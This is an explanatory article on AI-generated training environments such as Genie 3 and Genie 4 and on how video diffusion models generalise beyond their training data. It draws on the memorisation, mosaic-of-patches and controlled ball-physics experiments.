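# Generated training environments and the limits of their training data: what a video model can and cannot simulate

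## What is a generated training environment, and what counts as outside its data?

A generated training environment is an interactive world in which a neural network produces every image that an agent receives. The agent may be the control program of a robot, a driving system or a player in a video game. Each time the agent chooses an action, the network generates the next frame of video to match. Like older simulators, it lets an agent practise safely, so a driving system can crash repeatedly without hurting anybody. Engineers write the objects and laws of motion of an older simulator as code, whereas the network in a generated environment learned regularities from recorded video.

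Simulation is most useful for situations that are rare or dangerous in real life, such as a child running out between parked cars, but these are also the situations with the fewest recordings. So it matters how far a network trained on video can go beyond that video, and "beyond" has several meanings.

### How a video model becomes an environment

The network in question is a video model: it learned from a large collection of video to generate further frames from a text description, an image or earlier frames. A model that merely continues a clip is no environment yet, since nothing a viewer does can change what comes next. It becomes one when the prediction also depends on an action. Researchers use the wider term "world model" for any network that predicts how its surroundings respond to actions, and Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, give the general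 form, which in words is:

P(next state, next observation, reward | present state, action)

For a video model, the observation is a frame. The reward is a number that scores how well the agent is doing. The state is everything about the world that affects its future, including things out of view, such as a cyclist behind a lorry. The expression assigns a probability to each possible next moment, given the current state and the agent's action. Because a camera never shows the full state, the model has to infer it from the history of frames and actions.

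Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, writes out the resulting loop as an algorithm, first for a real environment and then with a learned model in its place. For a video model it runs like this:

1. A text prompt or an image fixes the first frame.
2. The policy, which is the rule (usually a second neural network) by which the agent chooses actions, takes the frame and returns an action such as "steer left".
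3. The video model takes the frames so far and the action, and draws one next frame from its probability distribution.
4. The new frame joins the history and goes to the policy, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the episode ends.

A rollout is one pass from the first frame to the last. Oh uses "rollout" only for sequences that a model generates and "trajectory" for a record of real interaction.

Step 3 is a random draw, so the same action in the same scene can turn out differently on a second run. This variation is often correct, since a pedestrian may or may not step off the kerb, but it can also be a defect. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures world models against traditional simulators and lists inconsistent consequences of identical actions among the common failures, along with objects that appear or vanish without cause. Step 4 feeds the model its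 own output, so if a parked car changes colour in frame 100, frame 101 starts from the wrong colour.

### Genie 3 and its successor

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, is one such system. From a text prompt, it generates a world that a user can move through in real time, at 24 frames per second and a resolution of 720p (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). The company also put SIMA, its general-purpose agent for 3D virtual worlds, into generated worlds. SIMA received a goal in each world and pursued it by sending navigation actions. Genie 3 received only the actions, not the goal, and generated what followed. It therefore could not score the agent, so training a policy this way requires a reward from another source.

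Genie 3's makers acknowledge several limits. It supported a few minutes of continuous interaction, with a visual memory of about one minute. Each minute has 1,440 frames, each built on the frames before it, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that inaccuracies tend to accumulate. A user could type a prompt to change the weather or add an object, but the agent itself could do little more than move about, so it could not practise a task such as unscrewing a jar. Interactions between several independent agents remained an unsolved problem, which matters for driving because traffic consists mostly of such interactions. Even so, the robotaxi company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 as the basis for a driving simulator, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, whose source is Wikipedia.

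Google DeepMind announced a newer version, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026, and it opened to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). It adds sound, and Google claims better collisions and more natural human movement. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, still lists independent agents, real places, legible text and short duration as limits, and adds the drift of objects and details over time. It no longer lists the narrow range of actions. That is weak evidence that the problem has gone, because in the page's robotics example a language model writes a plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as text captions, not motor commands.

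It is also unclear whether Genie 4 runs longer than Genie 3. The product page gives a figure of a few minutes, and The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* says scenes stay consistent for up to two. A later Japanese report, Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026), gives about one minute of continuous operation for Genie 4. It adds that Google has kept Genie 3 in service for longer explorations and raised its limit from 60 seconds to three minutes per generation. The same report describes one way to supply the missing reward, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash, a separate Google model, monitors the generated scene and assesses whether each step of a task has succeeded.

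### What a hand-built simulator offers instead

MuJoCo, which roboticists use for bodies in contact, and CARLA, a simulator for driving, belong to the older kind. In a hand-built simulator a programmer can set gravity or friction to any value, including values that occur nowhere on Earth, and the code works out the consequences. Take a car that brakes with locked wheels on a level road. Elementary mechanics gives its stopping distance as

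d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. With μ at 0.7, roughly a dry road, the car needs about 20 metres from 60 km/h and 81 metres from 120 km/h. Nobody has to have filmed a car at 120 km/h for the second figure to come out right. The programmer types in the speed.

A video model normally has no friction coefficient (μ) to set. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because current world models sample from the visual patterns in their training data and do not solve equations of motion. Of the 163 papers in their survey that implement a model (video or otherwise), only six offer a way to query object states or physical parameters while the simulation runs. A user can write "icy road" in the prompt, but how far the car slides depends on what the model learned about icy roads from video.

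Hand-built simulators are limited because somebody has to build everything in them. When it introduced Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) named the shortage of rich and diverse environments as the traditional bottleneck in training general agents. The code is also never a perfect copy of the world. For example, the friction is slightly wrong, the camera image is too clean, or the motors respond without delay. A policy that parks a car correctly in 95 of 100 simulated attempts may manage 70 in a real car park. This difference, called the sim-to-real gap, affects both kinds of simulator, and robotics researchers now measure it in generated worlds as well. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* describes the danger that an agent that learns from wrong physics could become very good at problems that exist only in the simulation.

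Domain randomisation is a standard remedy for unknown settings in hand-built simulators. Engineers who do not know the true friction pick a range that very probably contains it, say 0.2 to 0.9. They do the same for the mass of the car, the lighting and the position of the camera. At the start of each episode the simulator draws a new value for every setting, and training looks for the policy with the best average result over all the draws. If the ranges are wide enough, the real world is just one more draw. This works only if reality falls within the ranges and whatever differs in reality is among the settings. If the simulator has no variable for worn tyres, randomising the other settings will not prepare the policy for them. If the ranges are too wide, the policy may drive on every surface as if it were ice, because it has to cope with all of them.

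The nearest equivalent in a generated environment is to vary the prompts. Parker-Holder and Fruchter recommend prompted events for this purpose, as "what if" scenarios that prepare agents for the unexpected. But the engineer then knows only the wording of the prompts, and not which friction values the policy has practised on, as they would if they had randomised friction directly.

### Interpolation, recombination, extrapolation

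Suppose a video model's training data contain cars driving at 30 to 60 km/h, streets in snow, and streets lined with palm trees, but never snow and palms together. A user asks for three things: a car at 45 km/h, snow on the palms, and a car at 120 km/h.

The car at 45 km/h requires *interpolation*, prediction between values that the data contain. Errors here tend to be small even when the model has learned the wrong rule. If it had learned a straight line through the correct stopping distances at 30 and 60 km/h (5 and 20 metres), it would predict just under 13 metres at 45 km/h, when the correct distance is just over 11. Hardly anyone would notice the difference in a generated video.

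At 120 km/h the same line gives 51 metres instead of the true 81. Predicting beyond the range of the data like this is called *extrapolation*. A network could extrapolate correctly if it had learned that stopping distance grows with the square of speed. But between 30 and 60 km/h that rule and the line never differ by much more than a metre, so training on the recordings does little to favour the correct rule.

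Snow on palms is a different sort of request, because each element is familiar and only the combination is new. This is *recombination*, which papers also call combinatorial or compositional generalisation. How hard it is depends on whether the elements affect one another. To paint white on green fronds, the model may need only what it learned separately from snowy firs and sunlit palms. But neither set of recordings shows how a frond bends under the weight of snow, or when the snow falls off.

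### An objection from geometry

According to a well-known argument, these definitions fail for data such as images. The usual formal definition of interpolation uses the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the data points. In two dimensions, the hull is the smallest polygon without dents that encloses every point, as *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) illustrates. A new sample inside the polygon counts as interpolation, and one outside it counts as extrapolation.

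Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample practically never lands inside the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull goes to zero unless the number of points exceeds 2^(d/2) / d. Taken at face value, that threshold is about 11 trillion points for d = 100. A single colour frame at 720p has some 2.8 million dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel. The intuition, given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that in high dimensions nearly all the volume of a shape lies close to its surface, so even a new sample from the same source usually falls outside the hull.

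Test images can fall outside the hull of the training images even when a network's internal description replaces raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and a network already trained on it. They picked some of the 512 numbers that represent each image in the network and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the million training images. The share was 90% with 10 of the numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Yet networks like this one classify test images well. So on the geometric definition, extrapolation is routine and often harmless, and the claim that a video model cannot extrapolate would be false.

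I think the result means that the hull of pixels is the wrong measure of what lies outside the data, and one of the paper's experiments helps show why. It used points along a curve, each fixed by a single underlying number, and the points still fell outside one another's hull once the curve wound through enough dimensions. Points on a circle behave the same way: each lies outside the polygon formed by the rest, even when it sits between two neighbours. In a video of a moving car, speed is such an underlying number. A clip of a car at 45 km/h is not a weighted average of clips at 30 and 60 km/h, because averaging those would show two faint cars. The clip is therefore outside the data when measured in pixels, even though its speed is in the middle of the range.

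Distance from the data therefore has to be measured in factors relevant to the task, such as speed, weather, type of object or the action taken. Even then, the hull is too crude a test. If snow and palms are each scored 0 or 1, and the training data include scenes with neither, with snow alone and with palms alone, the data occupy three corners of a square. Snow with palms is the fourth corner, which lies outside the triangle formed by the other three, although neither factor has a new value. A hull test would group it with the car at 120 km/h, which is a good reason to treat recombination as a separate category. How far a case lies outside the hull also matters, since 65 km/h is a smaller step than 120. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds test images outside the hull even with 64 features, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

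The drawback of using factors is that somebody has to choose them. If the list includes speed and weather but not the state of the tyres, a skid on worn tyres will be counted as well covered even if the data includes no worn tyres.

### Whose data?

A situation that is rare or absent in training data is usually called *out-of-distribution*, but the term is incomplete without naming the data, because a generated environment involves at least three sets of it. Developers first train the video model on a broad collection of video (pretraining), then on a narrower one, such as robot or driving recordings (fine-tuning). The policy that acts in the finished environment has its own training data.

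The first two can differ enormously in size. Buntz (2025), in *Google’s Genie 3 breaks through the real-time barrier for AI world models*, reports that V-JEPA 2, a world model from Meta, learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings, a ratio of more than 16,000 to one. (V-JEPA 2 predicts abstract descriptions of what comes next and generates no frames, so it is a relative of the video models discussed here.)

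They also differ in kind. Say a developer pretrains a model on web video and fine-tunes it on recordings from city cars that drove at 30 to 60 km/h. Web video includes plenty of motorways, so the pretraining data shows what driving at 120 km/h looks like. But ordinary web video doesn't record steering angle or brake pressure. Only the city recordings link these actions to their results, and none of them shows hard braking at 120 km/h. The environment may then produce a convincing motorway on which the car stops in 51 metres. Some models make up for the missing records by inferring actions from the video itself, as Wang and colleagues report of the first Genie, but this cannot supply actions that nobody in the videos took.

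Suppose a policy then trains in that environment and makes a thousand emergency stops from 120 km/h. The policy now has plenty of experience with high-speed braking, but the action is still out-of-distribution for the video model, and the policy has learned to brake 30 metres too late. More rollouts do not correct the braking distance, since they all come from the same model and contain the same mistake. The opposite case, where the video model has ample data on snow but no rollout happened to include any, is easier to fix, because the developer can prompt for snow and train the policy further.

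## How does a video model produce anything new at all?

Video models can produce scenes that nobody filmed, which is why a developer can prompt for snow on palm trees. However, a network that perfectly met the training objective used for most of these models would only replay its training clips. Anything new that such a model produces therefore comes from the way it falls short of that objective.

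### Learning to remove noise

The method is called diffusion, and it underlies the large video models to which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, credit the recent progress in the field. Training repeats four steps:

1. The training program picks a clip, which to a computer is one long list of colour values.
2. The program picks a noise level σ and adds a random number of typical size σ to every value in the list. With a small σ the clip looks grainy, and with a large one it looks like television static.
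3. The network receives the noisy clip, the value of σ and any conditions, such as a caption, the preceding frames or an agent's action. It outputs an estimate of the clean clip.
4. The program computes the squared difference between the estimate and the original clip, and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it.

Generation starts from pure static. The network estimates a clean clip, which at this stage is only a blur. The program moves the static partway towards the estimate, lowers the noise level σ, and passes the result back to the network. After many rounds, no noise remains. Papers often describe the same process through the *score*, (D − x) / σ², which is an arrow that points from the noisy clip x towards the estimate D.

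### The ideal denoiser only copies

For a finite training set, there is an exact formula for the best possible estimate:

D(x, σ) = Σ xᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2σ²)

Here xᵢ is the i-th training clip and |x − xᵢ| is its distance from the noisy clip x. The weight wᵢ is proportional to the probability that noise of size σ would turn xᵢ into x, so nearby clips count for more. The weighted average of the training clips has the smallest expected squared error any network can achieve on the training set. Because it is a weighted average, it always lies within the convex hull of those clips.

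In a simple example, each "picture" is a single number, the training set contains only 0 and 10, and the noisy sample is 6. At σ = 10, the weights are exp(−36/200) ≈ 0.835 for 0 and exp(−16/200) ≈ 0.923 for 10, so the output is about 5.25. With so much noise, either picture could easily have ended up at 6, so the best estimate lies between them. At σ = 1, the weight of 10 is about 22,000 times that of 0, and the output is 9.9995.

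To generate a complete sample, the model steps through a series of noise levels. In the run below, the gap between sample and estimate shrinks in proportion to σ at each step.

| Noise level σ | Sample | Share of weight on the picture 10 | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.00 | 52% | 5.25 |
| 5 | 5.62 | 56% | 5.62 |
| 2 | 5.62 | 83% | 8.26 |
| 1 | 6.94 | over 99.9% | 10.00 |
| 0 | 10.00 | | |

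The sample ends exactly on a training picture. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) attribute this to positive feedback. As a sample gets closer to one example, that example gets more weight and pulls the sample harder. A sample that starts at 4 ends at 0 in the same way, and no sample ends at 7.

The calculation holds for video as well as for photographs, because it doesn't depend on what the numbers represent. A larger training set wouldn't help much. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin et al., 2025) reports that the ideal denoiser reproduces its training set unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and a single frame of video has millions of dimensions.

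When a generated environment conditions the video model on a steering angle, the ideal denoiser averages only over training clips with that angle. If no clip was recorded at that angle, there is nothing to average and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The training objective then does not determine the output, which depends entirely on how the network generalises from the angles in its training data.

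### Why trained networks stop short of copying

In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) sort the existing explanations for why diffusion models don't just copy their training data into three families: the network is too small to store the data, training ends before it can do so, or the architecture rules out copying. They also split "generalisation" into *novelty* (the outputs are not copies) and *fidelity* (the outputs match the real distribution). A simulator needs both, since pure static is perfectly novel but has no fidelity.

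Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. The networks began producing good faces after roughly 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the collection. They began copying training photographs much later, after about 300 steps per photograph in the collection, or some 300,000 steps for a collection of 1,000. With 32,768 photographs, the network still did about as well on unseen faces as on its training faces after 11 million steps. Larger collections delayed copying in the same way when every step used the whole collection, so the delay doesn't arise merely because the network is trained on each photograph less often.

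The one-number pictures help explain the delay. With training pictures at the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and very little noise, the ideal denoiser is a staircase that sends every sample to the nearest one. Networks tend to learn smooth functions before jagged ones, so early in training they learn something like a ramp through the steps. The ramp leaves a sample at 4.5 roughly where it is, and 4.5 is a new picture. This kind of novelty is interpolation, and the training pictures don't determine where the ramp should go beyond 10.

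Larger networks follow the same pattern, although Bonnaire and colleagues found that they start producing both good samples and copies sooner. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports generalisation before memorisation in networks with about half a billion parameters, and the same linear delay during fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Network size itself also affects whether a model copies. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) predicts the size at which copying takes over by finding where the training loss of a model that memorises crosses that of one that generalises.

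Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large models do not memorise because training stops long before copying would begin. That is plausible for a collection as a whole, but less reassuring for its rare cases. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) finds that real image models memorise and generalise at the same time, because their data are unbalanced. A video model trained on ten million clips may therefore generalise from most of them but still memorise the five that show a rare kind of accident.

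For Marion and Wu, the open question is what a network learns before it starts copying. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, networks went from generating new images to generating copies. As they did, the usual measures of distance between generated and real images were nearly the same against the training set as against unseen images. A developer who monitored only those scores would not notice that the model had begun to replay its data.

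### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli give the most specific account of what networks produce instead of copies, and it is one of the architectural explanations. They study convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across an image. This architecture imposes two restrictions. The network is *local*, meaning the output at each pixel depends only on a patch of surrounding pixels. It is also *equivariant*, meaning it treats all positions alike, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

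They then derived the best denoiser that obeys both restrictions. It is the earlier formula applied to each pixel separately:

D at pixel p = Σ c_q w_q / Σ w_q, with w_q = exp(−|x_p − q|² / 2σ²)

Now q runs over every patch in every training image, c_q is the colour at the centre of that patch, and x_p is the noisy patch around pixel p. The positive feedback still operates, but each neighbourhood settles on its own training patch, and distant neighbourhoods can settle on patches from different images. Equivariance alone would produce only shifted copies of whole training images, while locality alone would produce mosaics with every patch kept in its original position.

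As a simplified example, suppose we cut ten pictures into 16 patches each, then build images by filling each of the 16 positions with the patch from that position in any of the ten pictures. This gives 10^16 possible images, all made entirely of patches from the data, though fewer remain if neighbouring patches must match. Snow on palm trees could arise this way, provided the snowy patches and the palm patches fit together at the edges.

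In the theory, the patches overlap, which loosens the rule slightly. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if generation converges, each pixel takes exactly the central colour of the training patch that most closely matches its surroundings. Their smallest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of three by three pixels. The ideal denoiser can produce only those two images, while the local one can produce any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. There are exponentially many such patterns. Where black meets white, a patch contains both colours, which no training patch does, but each pixel is still either black or white.

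To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. They used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, small photographs (CIFAR-10) and faces. They measured agreement by r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. They report a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best model on each image set, and their detailed results for individual architectures range from 0.89 to 0.96. This is strong evidence because the theory predicts individual images, not just averages. But it needs one input from the trained network, the patch size, which shrinks as the noise falls.

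The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Some of the trousers the networks generate have three legs, and the formula's versions of them do too. In the late stages of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so a patch on one leg contains no information about how many other legs there are.

Large image and video models also contain attention layers, which let every part of an image affect every other part and so break the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula, unchanged, with an existing network that has such layers. The median r² over 100 images fell to about 0.77, against 0.48 for the ideal denoiser that only copies. Patches therefore still explain much of the image, but a substantial part has another source. Often the network seemed to turn part of the mosaic into a coherent object and smooth the background around it, a step that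 no formula yet predicts.

Researchers also disagree about where locality comes from. Lukoianov and colleagues trace it to the statistics of the images rather than the network's design. If they are right, a network without local filters could still build mosaics, which would make the theory more relevant to video models.

### More objects than the training images contained

A mosaic theory without conditions cannot explain how a model responds to requests, which a generated environment does at every step. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) extends the theory to conditions, using computer-drawn scenes of simple solids such as cubes and spheres. The training images contained one to three objects. At test time, Bradley asked for more than three and specified where each should go.

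Three models had the same training images and the same basic network but received different information about where the objects were. The first received a grid marking the position of every object and could place up to seven objects. The second received the position of only one randomly chosen object per training image and could place up to two. The third received all the positions as a list in random order and could place up to three. The criterion was generous, since a model passed at a given number if at least half of the images it generated had that many objects and at least 90% were missing no more than two.

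Bradley then measured what each part of the image depended on. In the model that reached seven, the score around a requested position depended on that request and little else while noise was high. In the other two models, it depended on distant requests or on none. Bradley calls the successful pattern a *local conditional score*, in which each pixel depends on only a few other pixels and a few of the conditions.

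That is a correlation, so Bradley also intervened. She rebuilt the model that had received one position per image so that it processed overlapping patches, each with access only to the requests that fell inside it. With the same data and labels, its limit rose from two objects to nine, though its counts were inexact. When nine objects were requested, 351 of 1,024 images had nine and 317 had ten. The failure returned when she enlarged the patches to the size of the whole image, so the improvement probably did not come from another part of the redesign. A patch-based model trained only on images with at most one object reached five, though some of the objects merged.

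Bradley also proves that scores have this local form exactly when the scene divides into separate regions, each controlled by one condition and independent of the rest. The theorem explains why counting cubes works and suggests where the mechanism should fail. Two parked cars on opposite sides of a street nearly meet the requirement, but two colliding cars do not, because each car's path depends on the other's. A weaker version of the theorem allows some dependence, but the error grows with it. A model's success at recombining objects is therefore little evidence that it can work out how they interact.

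The evidence is much less clear in a large model. Bradley examined SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model, with a prompt that asked for a dog, a horse and a cat from left to right. Each pixel did depend mostly on its neighbours when noise was low, but each word in the prompt affected different regions of the image almost equally, and the model rarely put all three animals in the right places. Bradley also found some separation between concepts such as animals and art styles in the network's internal features, but describes these results as only suggestive. A smaller model with known training data did produce a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination that its data lacked.

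### From still images to video

Research on video models themselves has focused more on copying than on invention. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, recovered training clips from every open video model they tested. They used 500 captions chosen because they tend to trigger copying, so the result is not an estimate of how often ordinary prompts produce copies.

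These definitions separate appearance from movement. A video copies *content* if any single frame reproduces a training frame. It copies *motion* if its pixels move much as they do in a training clip over several consecutive frames, excluding camera pans and static shots. A model can therefore show a new car on a new street skidding exactly as one recorded car did, and someone who checked only the scene's appearance would count it as new. Models fine-tuned on private video still reproduced public clips from their earlier training, so fine-tuning on robot recordings may not stop a model from reproducing its pretraining clips.

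Other work suggests that models reuse pieces more readily than whole clips. *VidLeaks* (2026), which describes a method for detecting whether a video was in the training data, reports that models tend to memorise striking frames or regions rather than entire sequences. *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026) traces the movement in generated videos back to influential training clips. Fine-tuning on clips chosen this way improved the motion. Both findings are compatible with a mosaic, but neither paper tests for one.

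The mathematics of the mosaic would also apply to video if small blocks of space and time replaced the square patches. Such blocks are regular enough to be reused. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) took blocks of four frames by 16 by 16 pixels from 5,050 videos and found that nine of 3,072 possible directions of variation account for 90% of the differences between them. For still patches of the same width, eight of 768 directions account for the same share.

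It is uncertain whether video models work with such blocks. Most use transformers with attention across the whole clip, and *TeDiO* (2026) points out that nothing in this design favours smooth change from frame to frame. *NABLA* (2025) reports that, in practice, attention goes mostly to nearby places and moments, although some parts of the network attend to a fixed frame, such as the first, to keep objects recognisable. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) studied nine training runs of the open video model Open-Sora and likewise found that a minority of attention units settle into local patterns between frames, but it could not show that these patterns affect video quality.

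A direct test would be to restrict attention in a video model and see which abilities remain. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) restricts attention in two image transformers, although information can still travel further over several layers than within one. Work on the mosaic theory itself is still far from video. Neogi and Iqbal (2026) build on the theory in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, with experiments on a toy grid and handwritten digits.

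One experiment includes driving video. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) compares models that predict continuous values, as diffusion does, with models that choose from a fixed set of categories. The continuous models were better at new combinations when the conditions described the scene completely, though accuracy on driving scenes was modest and the explanation remains speculative. The dependence on complete conditions fits Bradley's finding that a model did far better when its labels covered every object. Driving recordings usually don't describe the scene completely, because they log the steering and braking of the car with the camera but not of the other cars.

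If video models do build mosaics in time, they should have trouble generating speeds that are missing from their training data. Suppose every car in the training clips drives at 60 km/h or less. At 24 frames per second, no car advances more than about 0.7 metres per frame, while 120 km/h requires 1.4. A mosaic of recorded blocks could place the car on any street and in any weather, but no block would show a car moving fast enough. The closest match would be a slower car, so the generated car should drift back towards a speed seen in training. This prediction rests on an analogy with small image models, but researchers can test it in experiments with moving balls, where they set every speed in the training data themselves.

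## What happens when researchers control exactly what the model has seen?

Researchers can test whether a generated car drifts back towards familiar speeds only if they know every speed in the training data. Nobody knows this for a model trained on web video, so Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) made their own training videos with a simple physics program in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*.

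### Balls at known speeds

The program, a hand-built simulator called Box2D, produced three kinds of clip showing coloured balls moving in a flat, square world ten units wide. In uniform motion, one ball travelled sideways at a constant speed. In collision, two balls met head-on and bounced apart without losing energy. In free fall, a ball that was already moving sideways dropped under gravity. Each clip lasted 3.2 seconds and had 32 frames of 128 by 128 pixels. The balls in the training clips had radii between 0.7 and 1.5 units and speeds between 1 and 4 units per second.

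Kang and colleagues then trained diffusion models from scratch on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million of these clips. The models had 22, 90 or 310 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each model received the first three frames of a clip, enough to work out each ball's speed, and generated the other 29. The researchers scored the generated videos by locating the balls by colour, calculating their speeds and averaging the absolute difference from the correct speed. The simulator's own videos score 0.010 because reading positions off pixels introduces small errors, so a perfect model would also score about 0.010.

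In uniform motion, the largest of these models, trained on the most data, had an error of 0.012 on new clips within the training ranges. Its error rose to 0.427 on clips outside those ranges, with speeds up to 0.8 or from 4.5 to 6 and balls smaller or larger than any in training. If the error is in the same direction throughout a clip, an error of 0.012 leaves the ball less than half a pixel from its correct position at the end, while an error of 0.427 leaves it about 16 pixels away, an eighth of the picture's width.

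Larger models and data sets reduced the error only inside the training ranges, from 0.022 for the smallest model and data set to 0.012 for the largest. Outside those ranges, the 90-million-parameter model had errors of 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A 456-million-parameter model did no better. Collision and free fall followed the same pattern, with errors about ten times higher outside the ranges than inside. This makes sense because the larger data sets covered speeds from 1 to 4 more densely, but none contained a ball moving at 5.

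### Imitating the nearest case

To find out what the models do instead of applying a law, Kang and colleagues trained one only on balls moving at 1 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4 units per second. When its first three frames showed a ball at an intermediate speed, the ball tended to speed up or slow down until it resembled one of the two groups. The model had not learned the law of inertia, by which a free ball keeps its speed, even though this is about the simplest rule it could have learned from these clips.

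The missing speeds lay between speeds in the training data, so by the usual definition the model only had to interpolate. It failed because the gap was so wide. With a narrower gap, models continued the motion correctly for most of the missing speeds. They also improved when the researchers restored part of the missing range but kept the total at 200,000 clips, so the gain came from better coverage, not more data.

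The collision clips allow the same test in two dimensions, one for the speed of each ball. Kang and colleagues cut square holes out of the grid of speed pairs and measured the error after the collision. When training data surrounded a hole, the error inside it was nearly as low as on pairs the model had trained on. Pairs outside the convex hull of the training speeds had large errors. The convex hull is a useful guide here, although it was a poor one for pixels, because its two dimensions are the speeds that determine the outcome.

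Kang and colleagues also tested the effect of flipping images, a routine way to get more out of a data set. They trained one model on clips of balls moving from left to right at 2.5 to 4 units per second, and another on the same kind of clips plus their mirror images. They then tested both on slower balls, moving at 1 to 2.5 units per second. The model trained without mirror images sped the balls up. Adding mirror images introduced a new error, in which the model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction just after the three given frames.

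The researchers call this behaviour *case-based* generalisation, meaning that the model imitates the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. They suggest that a reversed clip was sometimes the closest match for a slow ball. Velocity alone can't explain such a match, because for a ball moving right at 1 unit per second, the nearest rightward training speed is 1.5 units per second away and the nearest leftward one is 3.5 away. The match must involve something cruder than velocity, perhaps the overlap between coloured pixels.

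Further tests support this idea. The researchers trained a model on only red balls and blue squares, then gave it three frames of a red square or a blue ball. In all 1,400 tests the object kept its colour and changed its shape, so a red square turned into a red ball. When the training clips contained small red balls and large blue ones, the ball kept its colour and changed its size in all 202 tests, so a large red ball shrank. Pairing the attributes in this way gave an order of colour, size, velocity and shape. When two attributes conflict, the model keeps the one earlier in the order and changes the other.

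Kang and colleagues explain the order by the number of pixels each change affects. Turning a square into the largest ball that fits inside it changes about 21% of its pixels, whereas turning it from red to blue changes all of them. They tested this explanation with a ring, which has to lose its outer edge and fill its hole to become a ball. The model then no longer always kept the colour and changed the shape, and a red ring could turn into either a red ball or a blue ring.

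The order is less rigid than these extreme cases suggest. When size and speed varied continuously, the model usually preserved both, and only the most extreme pairings drifted. Colour and speed conflicted more, and slow blue balls sped up a lot if the blue balls in training had been fast. In a control experiment with only red balls, speed and size stayed correct, so the drift came from the conflict between attributes.

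These results fit the theory that diffusion models build mosaics of training patches, but they don't confirm it. In these models, every part of a clip could influence every other part, so the architecture didn't force them to work with local patches. A network whose predictions level off towards the average of its training data would also pull unfamiliar speeds back into the familiar range.

### New combinations of familiar objects

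The models did much better when only the combination of objects was new. Kang and colleagues tested this with PHYRE, a simulator of falling and colliding objects. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as jars, bars and standing sticks, which allows 70 combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing and made 100,000 training videos for each of the others, varying the objects' sizes and positions at random. Ten people watched the generated videos and judged, on first impression, whether each one obeyed the laws of physics.

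| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, unseen combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

These results are for the 456-million-parameter model. When a 90-million-parameter model was trained on 60 combinations, 24% of its videos of unseen combinations were implausible, so a larger model helped here, unlike with the single balls.

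The six combinations in the smallest set were chosen to include every possible pair of objects. A model trained on them had plenty of examples of a jar with a bar and of a bar with a stick, but still failed on two thirds of the new groups. Training on every pair wasn't enough because the objects collide. A stick's final position depends on the bar that hits it, and the bar's path depends on the jar it struck earlier.

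Kang and colleagues conclude that researchers should collect more varied combinations, not just more video. But the table alone can't establish this, because the number of videos rose tenfold along with the number of combinations. A clean comparison would need a model trained on six combinations with a million videos of each, which they did not train.

Other results still support their conclusion. The model trained on six combinations had enough examples of those, since only 3% of its videos of familiar combinations were implausible. Every model trained for a million steps of 256 clips each, so the model with 60 combinations did not get more training in total. It trained on ten times as many different clips, each about a tenth as often. In the experiments with single balls, adding a hundred times as many clips from the same range did not improve results at speeds outside it, while filling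 part of a gap helped without any increase in data.

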